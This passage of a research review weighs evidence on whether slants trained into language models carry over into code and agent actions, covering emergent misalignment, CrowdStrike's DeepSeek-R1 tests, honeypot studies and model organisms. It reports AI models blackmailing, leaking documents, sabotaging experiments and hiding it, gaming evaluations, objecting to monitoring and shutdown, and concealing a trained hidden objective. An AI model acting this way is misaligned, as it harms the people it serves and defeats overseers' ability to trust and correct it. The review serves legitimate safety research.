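About half of the reported rise therefore came with fine-tuning on any comments at all, but the two models differ. Llama's rate rose by 6% after benign training and 35% after toxic training, so the toxic content seems to explain most of its change. Qwen's rose by 27% and 46%, so more than half of its rise needed no toxicity. (The two toxic figures average 40%, so Wu and colleagues must have combined the models in some other way to reach 34%.)

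The appendix gives separate Bandit and Pylint rates, in per cent, for six pairs of models with identical training settings:

| Model and training | Bandit, benign | Bandit, toxic | Pylint, benign | Pylint, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 pass through the data | 1.20 | 0.95 | 13.71 | 17.49 |
| Llama, 8 passes | 2.68 | 2.74 | 12.84 | 17.58 |
| Qwen, 1 pass | 5.11 | 4.66 | 6.12 | 7.74 |
| Qwen, 1 pass, larger adjustments | 4.65 | 6.14 | 13.17 | 13.19 |
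| Qwen, 2 passes | 3.93 | 4.26 | 7.91 | 9.14 |
| Qwen, 8 passes | 3.43 | 3.80 | 6.59 | 8.64 |

Across the six pairs, the toxic versions averaged 2.5 points worse than the benign ones, and Pylint accounts for about 90% of that gap. The average Bandit rate rose only from 3.50% to 3.76%, and in two pairs it was lower after toxic training. Wu and colleagues turned off several Pylint warnings unrelated to security, but the remaining errors can still be ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. The figures therefore support the claim that toxic training made the code sloppier more strongly than the claim that it made the code less secure.

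The size of the adjustments during training affected Qwen more than the content of the comments it was trained on. With one pass of training on benign comments, doubling the adjustment size raised the total rate from 11.2% to 17.8%. Switching from benign to toxic comments at the same settings added at most 2.4 points in any Qwen pair.

In the longer of the two matched Llama runs, all five toxic results were worse than all five benign ones, and the six pairs together show a clearly significant difference. But each set of five results comes from one trained model tested five times, so the significance test doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

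Wu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models wrote working code at least as often as the originals. This is true of Qwen, but three of the five fine-tuned versions of Llama solved fewer problems than the original. Before fine-tuning, Qwen solved 15.9% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 48.5% for Llama, a general-purpose model a quarter of its size. Qwen specializes in programming and should do far better, so something in the prompts or the scoring may have caused many of its answers to fail.

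HumanEval is poorly suited to finding security flaws because its problems require short, self-contained functions, which rarely handle passwords, databases or web requests. The same survey criticises the field for relying on toy problems in Python.

Toxicity also differs from an opinion. A model trained on abusive comments may become hostile or careless, and neither trait follows from a view on taxes. The experiment is still relevant to slants that are attitudes, such as hostility, which an office assistant could acquire from bad data. But Wu and colleagues measured only the code. Without a chat score, their results can't show how hostile the models became or how the shift in code compares with the shift in conversation.

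### DeepSeek-R1 and the customer's name

The best-known evidence on politics and code concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security firm CrowdStrike tested whether R1's code depended on who the customer was. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In the standing instructions, CrowdStrike told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and in most versions added a detail irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

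CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, which produced 30,250 answers per model. An LLM judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers by the same scheme, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. That is good for a judge, but its 9% error rate is slightly larger than the effect the study reports. The errors would matter most if the judge saw the customer's name and marked some customers' code more harshly. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the judge saw the name.

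With no added detail in the instructions, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for one of the Western models in the comparison, so R1's rate was not unusually high. When the instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

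Each version of the instructions produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from a single version, the standard error of the gap (its typical size if only chance were at work) is about

√[(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 250] = 0.0375,

or 3.75 percentage points. The observed gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, just over the usual threshold of 1.96. If CrowdStrike instead pooled many neutral versions to get its baseline, the figure could be as high as 2.9.

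But five answers to the same task are likely to share the same flaw. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 250 answers are equivalent to about 83 independent answers, and the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the two published percentages aren't enough to make one.

The number of comparisons weakens the result further. Even if none of the 120 added details had any effect, we would expect about two of them to land at least 2.2 standard errors above the baseline by chance. A firm that reports only its most striking case may be reporting one of those. Uren suspects something similar. He points out that CrowdStrike gives a rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet without the control system.

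CrowdStrike states that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet each led to significantly less secure code. If it combined all the versions that mention Tibet, it had far more than 250 answers, and the finding could be reliable. Nobody outside the company can check this without the other rates. CrowdStrike also sells security products, which is another reason to want the full results.

Earlier figures from the same research make the Tibet result look weaker and another result look stronger. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* cites a *Washington Post* report that 22.8% of R1's programs for an industrial control system had flaws when the request named no group. If those runs are comparable, nearly half of the 8.2-point rise came from specifying the control system, and adding Tibet accounts for the other 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors.

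The share was 42.1% for a control system run by the Islamic State. That is 19 percentage points above the share for the neutral request, a gap of nearly five standard errors if each figure is based on 250 answers. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, even allowing for repeated tasks and many comparisons. But developers everywhere train models not to help terrorists, so the largest effect in the study may have little to do with loyalty to the Chinese government.

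In one of CrowdStrike's two longer examples, R1 wrote a PayPal payment program for a financial institution in Tibet. The program had secret values written into the code and used invalid PHP, but R1 assured the user that it followed PayPal's best practices. Without the mention of the institution, the same request produced a secure program. In the other example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group and left out the login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. R1 repeatedly made serious errors on this task, while CrowdStrike found much milder flaws in websites for a football fan club. The invalid PHP would stop the payment program from working at all, which looks more like a general drop in quality than a hidden trap.

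The refusals are the firmest result. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. That gap is too wide to be chance. CrowdStrike could also read R1's reasoning, which in some cases included a plan for the whole program before the refusal. Since CrowdStrike ran the openly released model with no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights. For the firm's manager, a refusal is the less dangerous outcome, because she knows she has no form and can go elsewhere.

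### An attempt to repeat the result

In the forum post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes an independent test run with Aditya Singh in a research training programme. They tried two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a neutral control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. They noticed no differences, either on the five-point scale or with a judge that gave yes-or-no answers about specific flaws.

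With 100 answers per condition, this test was too small to settle whether a trigger makes the code less secure. By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 answers per condition. The judge also counted 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. One reader looked through the answers and agreed that the code was insecure, so CrowdStrike's much lower starting figure of 19% may be due to its tasks, cut-off or judge.

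Two of the other tests in the gersonkroiz post don't use an LLM judge. One used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that CrowdStrike helped create and that scans code automatically. It again found no noticeable difference. If R1's usual rate on that benchmark were near 19%, a test of this size would miss an 8-point rise about a third of the time. The other test used general programming problems, which R1 solved normally even when the instructions were strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 began to refuse only when the instructions linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

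The two researchers acknowledge in the post that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they themselves have no security background. Their results make a large, general drop in R1's coding ability unlikely, but they could have missed a modest rise in security flaws.

### What could have caused it?

CrowdStrike conjectures that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese law requires, and that the model came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. Less secure code would then be an accidental side effect, similar to emergent misalignment, and a slant trained into political chat answers would have carried over into code quality. CrowdStrike didn't test a version of R1 without the political training.

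R1 does have a slant in chat. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its answers with those of mostly Western models on 100 questions that are sensitive in China and 100 that are sensitive in the United States. R1's answers stood out on the China questions but not on the U.S. ones. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't stand out on either set, which suggests that how a company runs the model also affects its answers.

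Tom's Hardware reports several other causes, raised by the *Washington Post*, that could produce the same pattern in the code. R1 may have learned from more and better examples of code written for American customers, who received the most secure programs in the test. There is presumably little such material for Tibet. Regardless of their political content, the words in the prompt might also make the request less like those R1 handles best.

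CrowdStrike comes close to supplying the missing control with its test of a smaller model, made by training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on R1's answers. This model showed the same biases, often in a more extreme form. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which R1's political censorship also passed to models trained on its answers. If the original Llama wrote equally secure code for every customer, the slant would have to come from R1's answers. CrowdStrike reports results for an unnamed Western model of the same size, but only for requests with no trigger. And if R1's answers included code for sensitive customers, the smaller model could have learned its flaws directly from that code.

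*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern in a DeepSeek-R1 model's internal numbers, called a feature, that is linked to agreement with the Chinese government. Researchers can turn this feature up or down while the model answers questions about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. Turning it down while the model writes code for a Tibetan customer would be another, direct test of CrowdStrike's conjecture. If the flaws did not become less common, the political slant would be a less likely cause.

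The cleanest experiment would train the slant from scratch, then ask the slanted model and a matched control for the same web form, once for a customer the slant should favour and once for a customer it should not. The experimenter would measure the gap between the two customers in each model and subtract the control's gap from the slanted model's. This calculation combines four uncertain rates instead of two, so it needs more answers. Detecting a gap the size of CrowdStrike's, with no gap in the control, would take about 770 independent answers for each combination of model and customer.

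The code of DeepSeek's newer models would also be worth testing, since the slant in chat has clearly persisted beyond R1. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China. A test of its code could start from this large, well-measured difference.

### Sabotage and malicious requests

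CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code, but some readers took its result as evidence of sabotage. According to Uren, US congressman Darin LaHood presented the result as proof that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool to undermine national security. Uren thinks the technical findings don't entirely justify this claim.

R1 could sabotage code without DeepSeek planning it, since a hostile attitude could arise by accident. But the reasoning that CrowdStrike quotes suggests R1 was not sabotaging the code. It describes Falun Gong as a sensitive group, raises the possibility that helping would break R1's policies, and then turns to the technical side. A stronger test would give R1 its own flawed program in a fresh conversation, without the customer's name, and ask it to look for security problems. If R1 found the flaw every time, lack of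 knowledge would probably not explain why it wrote the flawed code.

A model can also write flawed code without being hostile in chat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, the same kind of data that had caused emergent misalignment in earlier work. During training, they added an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When they removed the instruction afterwards, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers in chat. They suggest that because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, there is less pressure during training to change the model's general character. Developers therefore can't infer from a model's good behaviour in chat that its code is secure.

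The same researchers came close to testing the opposite direction. Like Gupta and colleagues, they found that models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, gave some misaligned chat answers. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers also had a security test, with 100 coding requests similar to the insecure training data and further problems from two general programming benchmarks, but they report its results only for models trained on insecure code. Running it on the models with unpopular tastes would show whether training only on chat answers can make code less secure.

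In the same test, the models trained on insecure code wrote highly insecure web applications, the kind of program in most of their training examples, but less insecure solutions to the general programming problems. Part of the reason may be that such problems offer fewer chances to write insecure code. An attitude learned in conversation may weaken even more, because conversation is less like the code being tested, so a test on simple exercises could easily miss it.

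Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* that general harmful fine-tuning with no programming in it can weaken a model's refusal of requests for openly malicious code. Those training examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests, which opinions about tax do not do. Opinionated training might still weaken refusals as a side effect, and an experimenter would need the matched control to tell whether the opinions were responsible.

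## Does a trained slant change what a tool-using agent does?

When the firm's manager asks the model for a web form, she can have someone check the code before a customer sees it, but if she lets the model order supplies, it can spend her money before anyone checks its choice.

### From answers to actions

Suppose she types, "We're nearly out of printer paper, please order some for under £100." The software around the model sends it her request along with pages of standing instructions, a list of tools (a catalogue search, e-mail, an order form) and perhaps a month of old messages. The model then writes a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format, to search for A4 paper. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. This repeats until the order has gone through.

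A slant against workers' cooperatives could affect the model's actions at several points. The model might never e-mail the cooperative for a quote, or it might reject the cooperative's paper over a delivery charge that it ignores from other suppliers. The manager would see only a confirmation, but a researcher could read every tool call in the log.

Long jobs also give a small slant more chances to matter. If each step has a probability p of a slanted choice and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such choice in n steps is

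1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a slant has a 1% chance of changing each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 40% chance of changing at least one of 50 steps. Real steps aren't independent, and an early one can determine later ones. For example, if the model never looks up a supplier, it can't order from that supplier.

Other features of agent work make carry-over less likely. The economics answers follow short questions, which look nothing like the long mix of instructions and search results before a tool call. Agent tasks also have a goal, and when Slama and colleagues gave agents tasks with correct answers, the models' preferences had no detectable effect on the agents' success.

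Researchers have mostly tested agents for serious misconduct, which is easier to recognise than favouritism. Their usual tool is a honeypot, an invented situation that gives the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In the best-known set, called agentic misalignment, the model handles a company's e-mail. The messages reveal that Kyle, an executive, is about to have the model wiped and is having an affair, so the model could blackmail him. In other scenarios, it could leak confidential documents or cause a death.

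Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built more elaborate honeypots with files, colleagues and weeks of chat history. In one, the model has to run an experiment that the chat history shows it objecting to. Models from several companies sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission. Most of them told the team, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid what it had done. So an agent can act on an objection even when instructed to carry on. But the objection came from the message history, so the test shows the effect of a prompt and doesn't establish whether an attitude from training would have the same effect. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, and some models wrote that they might be in a test.

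### Ethical advice in chat and conduct with tools

In Anthropic's Claude 4 models, good behaviour in chat did not carry over well enough to tool use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of the data meant to make these models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for earlier models, which people used mainly for conversation, but Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in the honeypots. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was the lack of tool use in the safety data.

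They then tried to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful action in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Training on about 10,000 transcripts of similar honeypots in which the model didn't take the harmful action lowered the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them, with 85 million tokens (pieces of text), lowered it to about 1%. These improvements are all trained-in behaviour, because the training examples already showed an agent resisting a honeypot.

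Their other dataset contained only chat. A user describes a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model, which has no tools, gives careful advice. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of this advice also lowered the rate of harmful actions to about 1%.

This is the clearest measured case of a disposition carrying over from chat answers into an agent's actions. The answers in the dataset had gone through several drafts, and in the last step Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on the answers without this last rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. Both versions had the same chat format and ethical subject matter, so most of the improvement must come from what the rewritten answers contained.

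The result is less informative about political slants than its size suggests. The kind of output changed between training and testing, but the subject changed much less, since both concern the temptation to break rules for a good cause. The advice also reinforced a character that Anthropic had already trained into Claude, whereas fine-tuning a model to dislike cooperatives has no such existing character to reinforce. The training also used 3 million tokens, far more text than the 200 economics answers that Graham and colleagues used.

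Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct conduct. If so, the economics answers might carry over better than a list of bare verdicts, because they include reasons for their conclusions.

Two smaller findings concern the appearance of the prompt. In one experiment, the team trained Claude on harmful chat requests and added tool descriptions and more varied standing instructions. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the honeypots improved faster than with plain chat, by a small but significant amount. Part of the gap between chat and agent work may therefore come from how unfamiliar the agent's prompt looks. In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A trained trait may be partly tied to the character a model usually plays, in which case naming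 a purchasing agent "Alex" could change how much of the trait appears.

A good score on a honeypot can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Similarly, a developer might train an agent to choose fairly between paper suppliers and find that it still chooses unfairly between caterers.

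### Models that claim to be conscious

Kutasov and colleagues strengthened a disposition that most people would welcome, whereas *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of training a model to express a new and contested opinion. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. The researchers fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They tested 20 preferences that the training never mentioned, and used control models, including one trained to say that it was not conscious and one trained to be a toaster.

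In conversation, the new model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring the reasoning of language models, and asked for more autonomy and lasting memory. Fine-tuning shifted Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same directions, but less. Telling an unmodified GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues found the reverse with their economics examples.

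The researchers tested actions in three ways. In multi-turn collaborative tasks, a simulated user worked with the model on a document. One document was a proposal for analysing the reasoning of language models for safety purposes. When the user invited the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to contribute, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring and protected the privacy of the reasoning. The researchers also tested whether the model refused tasks and how it behaved in the agentic misalignment scenarios.

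The edits to the proposal show that the slant carried over from training on short answers about the model's own nature to a policy document. If a company had adopted the draft, its monitoring rules would have been weaker. But the model made its changes openly and only when the user asked it to contribute. Chua and colleagues never saw it subvert a task, and it continued to help with work that it said conflicted with its preferences. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) also summarise the finding as the models remaining "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks.

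The pattern suggests that a slant affects what an agent does only when the task leaves room for it, such as an invitation to add to a proposal or, for the manager's agent, a free choice of supplier. Chua and colleagues accept that most of their tests measure what models say, and they call for a fuller set of tests of behaviour. Their subject is also unusual because a preference about monitoring concerns the model's own treatment, so an opinion about taxes or laptops might not affect actions in the same way.

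### A pro-American model with access to e-mail

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closest to giving a politically slanted model tools to use. They trained OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules. Three are conventional rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two require the model to favour America and to prefer six cheeses common there, such as Colby, over six European ones.

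The constitution has three versions. The "bare" version gives no reasons for the rules. In the "assigned" version, the model must follow the rules because they are in its constitution. The "value-grounded" version derives the other four rules from loyalty to America.

Each model first trained on about 25 million tokens of invented documents describing its character. It then trained on about 5,100 questions and answers. Roughly 2,050 of these concerned the constitution, and the rest were mathematics and programming problems. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution. None of these stages included tool use, so anything that appeared in an agent test did carry over, but the documents may have contributed as much as the chat answers.

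The commercial slant was strong in chat. When a user was choosing between IBM and the Japanese company Fujitsu for a business, all three models recommended IBM. Across 60 such pairs, the trained models almost always picked the American company, while the original model rarely did.

Khursheed and colleagues then ran 36 agentic misalignment prompts 20 times each. The next table compares the results with those of a chat test, in which a judge looked for subtle misalignment in 200 answers to eight open questions.

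| Model | Chat answers flagged as subtly misaligned | Harmful actions as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Assigned rules | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Bare rules | 32.5% | 6.5% |
| Value-grounded rules | 40.5% | 3.7% |

The assigned and bare versions take harmful actions reliably more often than the original, but the value-grounded version does not. Among the three trained models, the ranking in chat is the reverse of the ranking in action, so anyone who had used the chat test to choose the safest one with an e-mail account would have chosen the worst. However, three models could easily fall in this order by chance, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution. The judge also flagged many answers just for being pro-American.

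None of the models blackmailed anyone, and deaths were extremely rare, so nearly all the harmful actions must have been leaks. If the prompts divide evenly among the three scenarios, as the published sample counts suggest, the assigned version leaked documents roughly 29% of the time when it had the chance, and the original about 7%.

The leaks don't look like loyalty to America. In one published example, a single line in the standing instructions outweighed the trained slant. The line gave the agent the goal of serving Chinese interests. Despite its pro-American training, the assigned version forwarded confidential technical specifications to an outside address and wrote that its work had served "Chinese technological leadership". The original model refused on the same prompt because the files contained trade secrets.

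A side effect of the training might explain the leaks better. When preparing the questions and answers, the team discarded any whose reasoning relied on OpenAI's built-in policies instead of the new constitutions. These forbid help with weapons, violence and abuse, but they don't mention confidential files. The original model's refusal began with the thought that forwarding trade secrets might violate policy. Training may have weakened this habit of consulting policy without putting another rule in its place. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test this, but a control model trained the same way on a constitution without the American rule would help settle it.

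Results for the rule against gaming an evaluation show more directly where carry-over stopped. After the character training, the models cheated less than the original model on short written tasks with a flawed scoring method, such as a thank-you note that scores points for words like "grateful". But they cheated about as often as the original on software repairs whose tests contradict the task and can only be passed by cheating.

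The team next trained the models in programming environments that rewarded cheating. This raised the original model's cheating rate on another set of impossible programming tasks from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. In some runs, the team filled about a quarter of each training step with conversational questions about the constitution, including questions about gaming a metric, and rewarded the right answers. This did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks, but on the short written tasks the models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

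The two experiments set different problems, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of Anthropic's ethical advice. Claude's training did not reward blackmail while it was learning to give good advice, whereas these models' training rewarded both honest answers in conversation and cheating in code. Under those conditions, a model can learn both. Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference. That counts against the explanation Kutasov and colleagues favour, although gpt-oss-20b is a much smaller model and the reasons came from a constitution instead of worked advice.

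### Training on tool use itself

A slant can enter an agent much more directly if the training data already consist of tool calls. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of agents at work. Each record is a sequence of instructions, tool calls and results, with no reasoning in between. In the harmful set, the agent does its job but also takes unauthorised steps, such as lowering another program's priority so that its own program runs faster.

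Dixit then ran the scenario about leaking confidential documents 1,000 times with each model.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

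Both the training and the test involve tool calls, so this is bad conduct spreading from one agent task to another, from computer housekeeping to corporate secrets, rather than carrying over from chat. The spread was also limited. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every model, and tests found no scheming against developers.

Removing the harmful steps had almost no effect. Dixit attributes this to the model that wrote the records, which had been instructed to include misconduct and left traces of it throughout. The gaps may also matter, because a record with steps cut out shows an agent moving from one action to another without the checks in between. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe after deleting every objectionable action from it.

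The harmless records are more important for judging the chat experiments. Training on the harmless set from Gemini more than tripled the leaks, which accounts for over half of the rise seen with the harmful records. Fine-tuning on tool use apparently weakened the model's caution even when the data contained no wrongdoing. In the agent test, Khursheed and colleagues compared their character-trained models only with the original model, so some of the extra leaks they found could come from fine-tuning itself rather than the trained character. Dixit's figures come from one prompt per scenario, and different wording might give quite different rates.

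### Purchases, hiring and budgets

Testing whether a model will blackmail someone or leak information is a poor way to learn how it would handle a routine purchase, such as a manager's order of paper. A model can consistently favour one supplier without breaking any rule, and a honeypot test, which tempts the model to misbehave, would not reveal it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a political or commercial opinion into a model through chat answers alone and then lets the model use tools to buy goods, hire staff or divide a budget.

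Some studies cover parts of such a test. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people completed a budget exercise after talking with a politically biased model. Even participants with opposing politics moved towards the model's position, and recognising the bias didn't prevent this. A slant in chat can affect how money is spent, but people made these decisions after hearing the model's arguments. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado had language models choose between two candidates in scenarios such as loan approval and résumé screening. An experimenter could give the same choices to a left-tuned and a right-tuned model, and add the tools a recruiter would use.

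The pro-American models would be a good starting point for a test of purchasing, because their slant in chat is already known to be very large. They would need retraining without the invented documents, so that any slant in their purchases could come only from the chat answers. The agent would then order office supplies from a catalogue of American and foreign sellers, with the sellers' positions rotated, and the log would show which sellers it considered and which it chose.

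Varying the price would show how much the slant costs. Let d be the percentage by which the American product is dearer. If the chance of an American order follows the usual S-shaped curve,

P(American) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bd)),

then the agent is equally likely to choose either product when d = a/b. Suppose the fitted values are a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The agent picks the American product 65% of the time at equal prices, and is indifferent when it costs 3% more. If a matched control is indifferent at 0%, the chat training has cost the firm up to 3% on orders where an American seller competes with a cheaper one. A manager can use that figure more easily than a score on a political scale.

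Ishikawa and colleagues used a control that would suit this experiment. They trained one group of small models to express feelings by rewarding human-like answers, and a second group with the rewards reversed. They repeated each kind of training five times, in pairs of runs that started from the same random values. They tested the models on benchmark questions, including some on planning, but gave them no tools. Reversing the rewards used for the pro-American models would produce a group that favours foreign companies, and experimenters would then compare the two groups' orders.

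The experimenter should also repeat the test after training the agent on ordinary tool use, which a firm might do before deploying it. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, further reinforcement learning often wore away the preference for America, even when the rewards were unrelated to it, but the preference for American cheese mostly survived.

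## Do implanted objectives and beliefs reach outputs that training never showed?

When an agent leaks a document or passes over a supplier, it is often hard to tell which part of its training is responsible. This is easier with a model organism, a model that researchers have given a flaw in order to study it. They know what they implanted and which examples they used, so they can leave some kinds of output out of the training and check whether the flaw appears in them.

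### A model trained to chase high scores

Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models can be biased towards features that people don't want. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained one of Anthropic's Haiku models to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

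*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its training data. The supposed biases cover many kinds of tasks. One favours chocolate in every recipe, another favours a variable naming style that Python programmers avoid, and a third penalises health answers that tell the user to see a doctor. If training gave the model a general aim of scoring highly, it should pick up all these habits, including any that its training examples never showed.

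The team first trained Llama on invented articles about reward models that described 52 biases. They then used direct preference optimisation on pairs of chat answers. To build the pairs, they had the model write six answers to each of many ordinary prompts, four of them under an instruction to maximise its score. An answer's score was the number of applicable biases it showed. The team paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its aim.

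Five of the 51 biases in the second stage were held out for testing, and the team removed every answer where one of those five applied or could have applied. (The 52nd is presumably the bias against admitting that flawed rewards shaped the model, which the last round trained.) The team wrote 100 questions for each of the five held-out biases and five of the trained ones, and an LLM judge checked whether the model's answers exploited them. Preference training raised the rate of exploitation for both groups, and it stayed high after the last round.

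The questions made each bias as easy to exploit as possible. One asked for a traditional hummus recipe, and another for home remedies after two days of vomiting blood. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary requests, which give the model less obvious chances to exploit a bias.

### Which stage explains which result?

The results differ in what the model could have learned from each stage.

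| Result for Llama | Did the documents describe the bias? | Did the chat pairs show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits trained biases more after preference training | Yes | Yes |
| Exploits held-out biases more after preference training | Yes | No |
| Exploits held-out biases less after ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Exploits a new bias, described only in the prompt, slightly more | No | No |

Either stage could explain the first result. The model could have learned about the held-out biases only from the documents, but the chat pairs made it act on that information more often. So training on chat answers that exploited some biases changed the model's behaviour on others.

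The test in the last row best isolates a general aim of getting high scores. The team gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour some feature, such as bullet points. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer had that feature. In comparison versions, the article attributed the same preference to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model aiming for high scores should follow the preference more when it is attributed to reward models. For the original Haiku model, the difference between the reward-model version and the others grew by 11 percentage points over training. For Llama it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped, so Llama may have learned little beyond the biases in its documents.

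The third row is the most relevant to the office assistant, which learned its slant through ordinary fine-tuning. When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama only on the higher-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more, and the held-out biases less, than it had after training on the documents.

They suspect that their filter caused the drop. Suppose the chocolate bias was held out, but the filter missed a few soup recipes. Ordinary fine-tuning on a recipe without chocolate teaches the model to leave chocolate out. Preference training compares a better answer with a worse one, so if both soups lack chocolate, its absence has little effect, and the model mainly learns from the other differences between them. The team didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the drop reflects imperfect data more than a limit of ordinary fine-tuning.

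The network's internal activity also provides some evidence that the habits are connected. One feature became active when the model exploited different biases, for instance by adding a country's population or recommending a film, and when it processed the documents about those biases. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it isn't specific to exploiting biases.

### Were any of the held-out biases about code or recipes?

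Sheshadri and colleagues don't name the five held-out biases, so their result can't show whether the aim reached code, recipes or medical advice. Bricken, Wang and colleagues give a fuller account of the biases in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), where they had AI agents do the human teams' job. Anthropic published the log of one such investigation, which lists 139 odd behaviours in the original model. Fourteen are programming habits, such as writing database queries that fetch every column whether or not the program needs them all.

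The list is a rough guide at best. The agent could search the training data, so it may have listed some habits that it found in the documents but never saw in the model's code. It also listed a preference for the colour red that the model claimed but didn't show.

If 14 of the 51 biases do concern programming, and the researchers chose the five test biases at random, the chance that at least one was about code is

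1 − (37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.81.

Even so, at least nine programming biases would have stayed in the training set. A held-out habit in Ruby could then show that the aim had spread from one programming language to another, but not from conversation to code. A better test would hold out every programming bias. Since the team released its data, another group could run that test without creating new documents.

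### Planted facts

Implanting a fact gives a simpler test than implanting an aim, because the fact often determines what a piece of work should contain. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were mundane, like the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Others contradicted basic science, like the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

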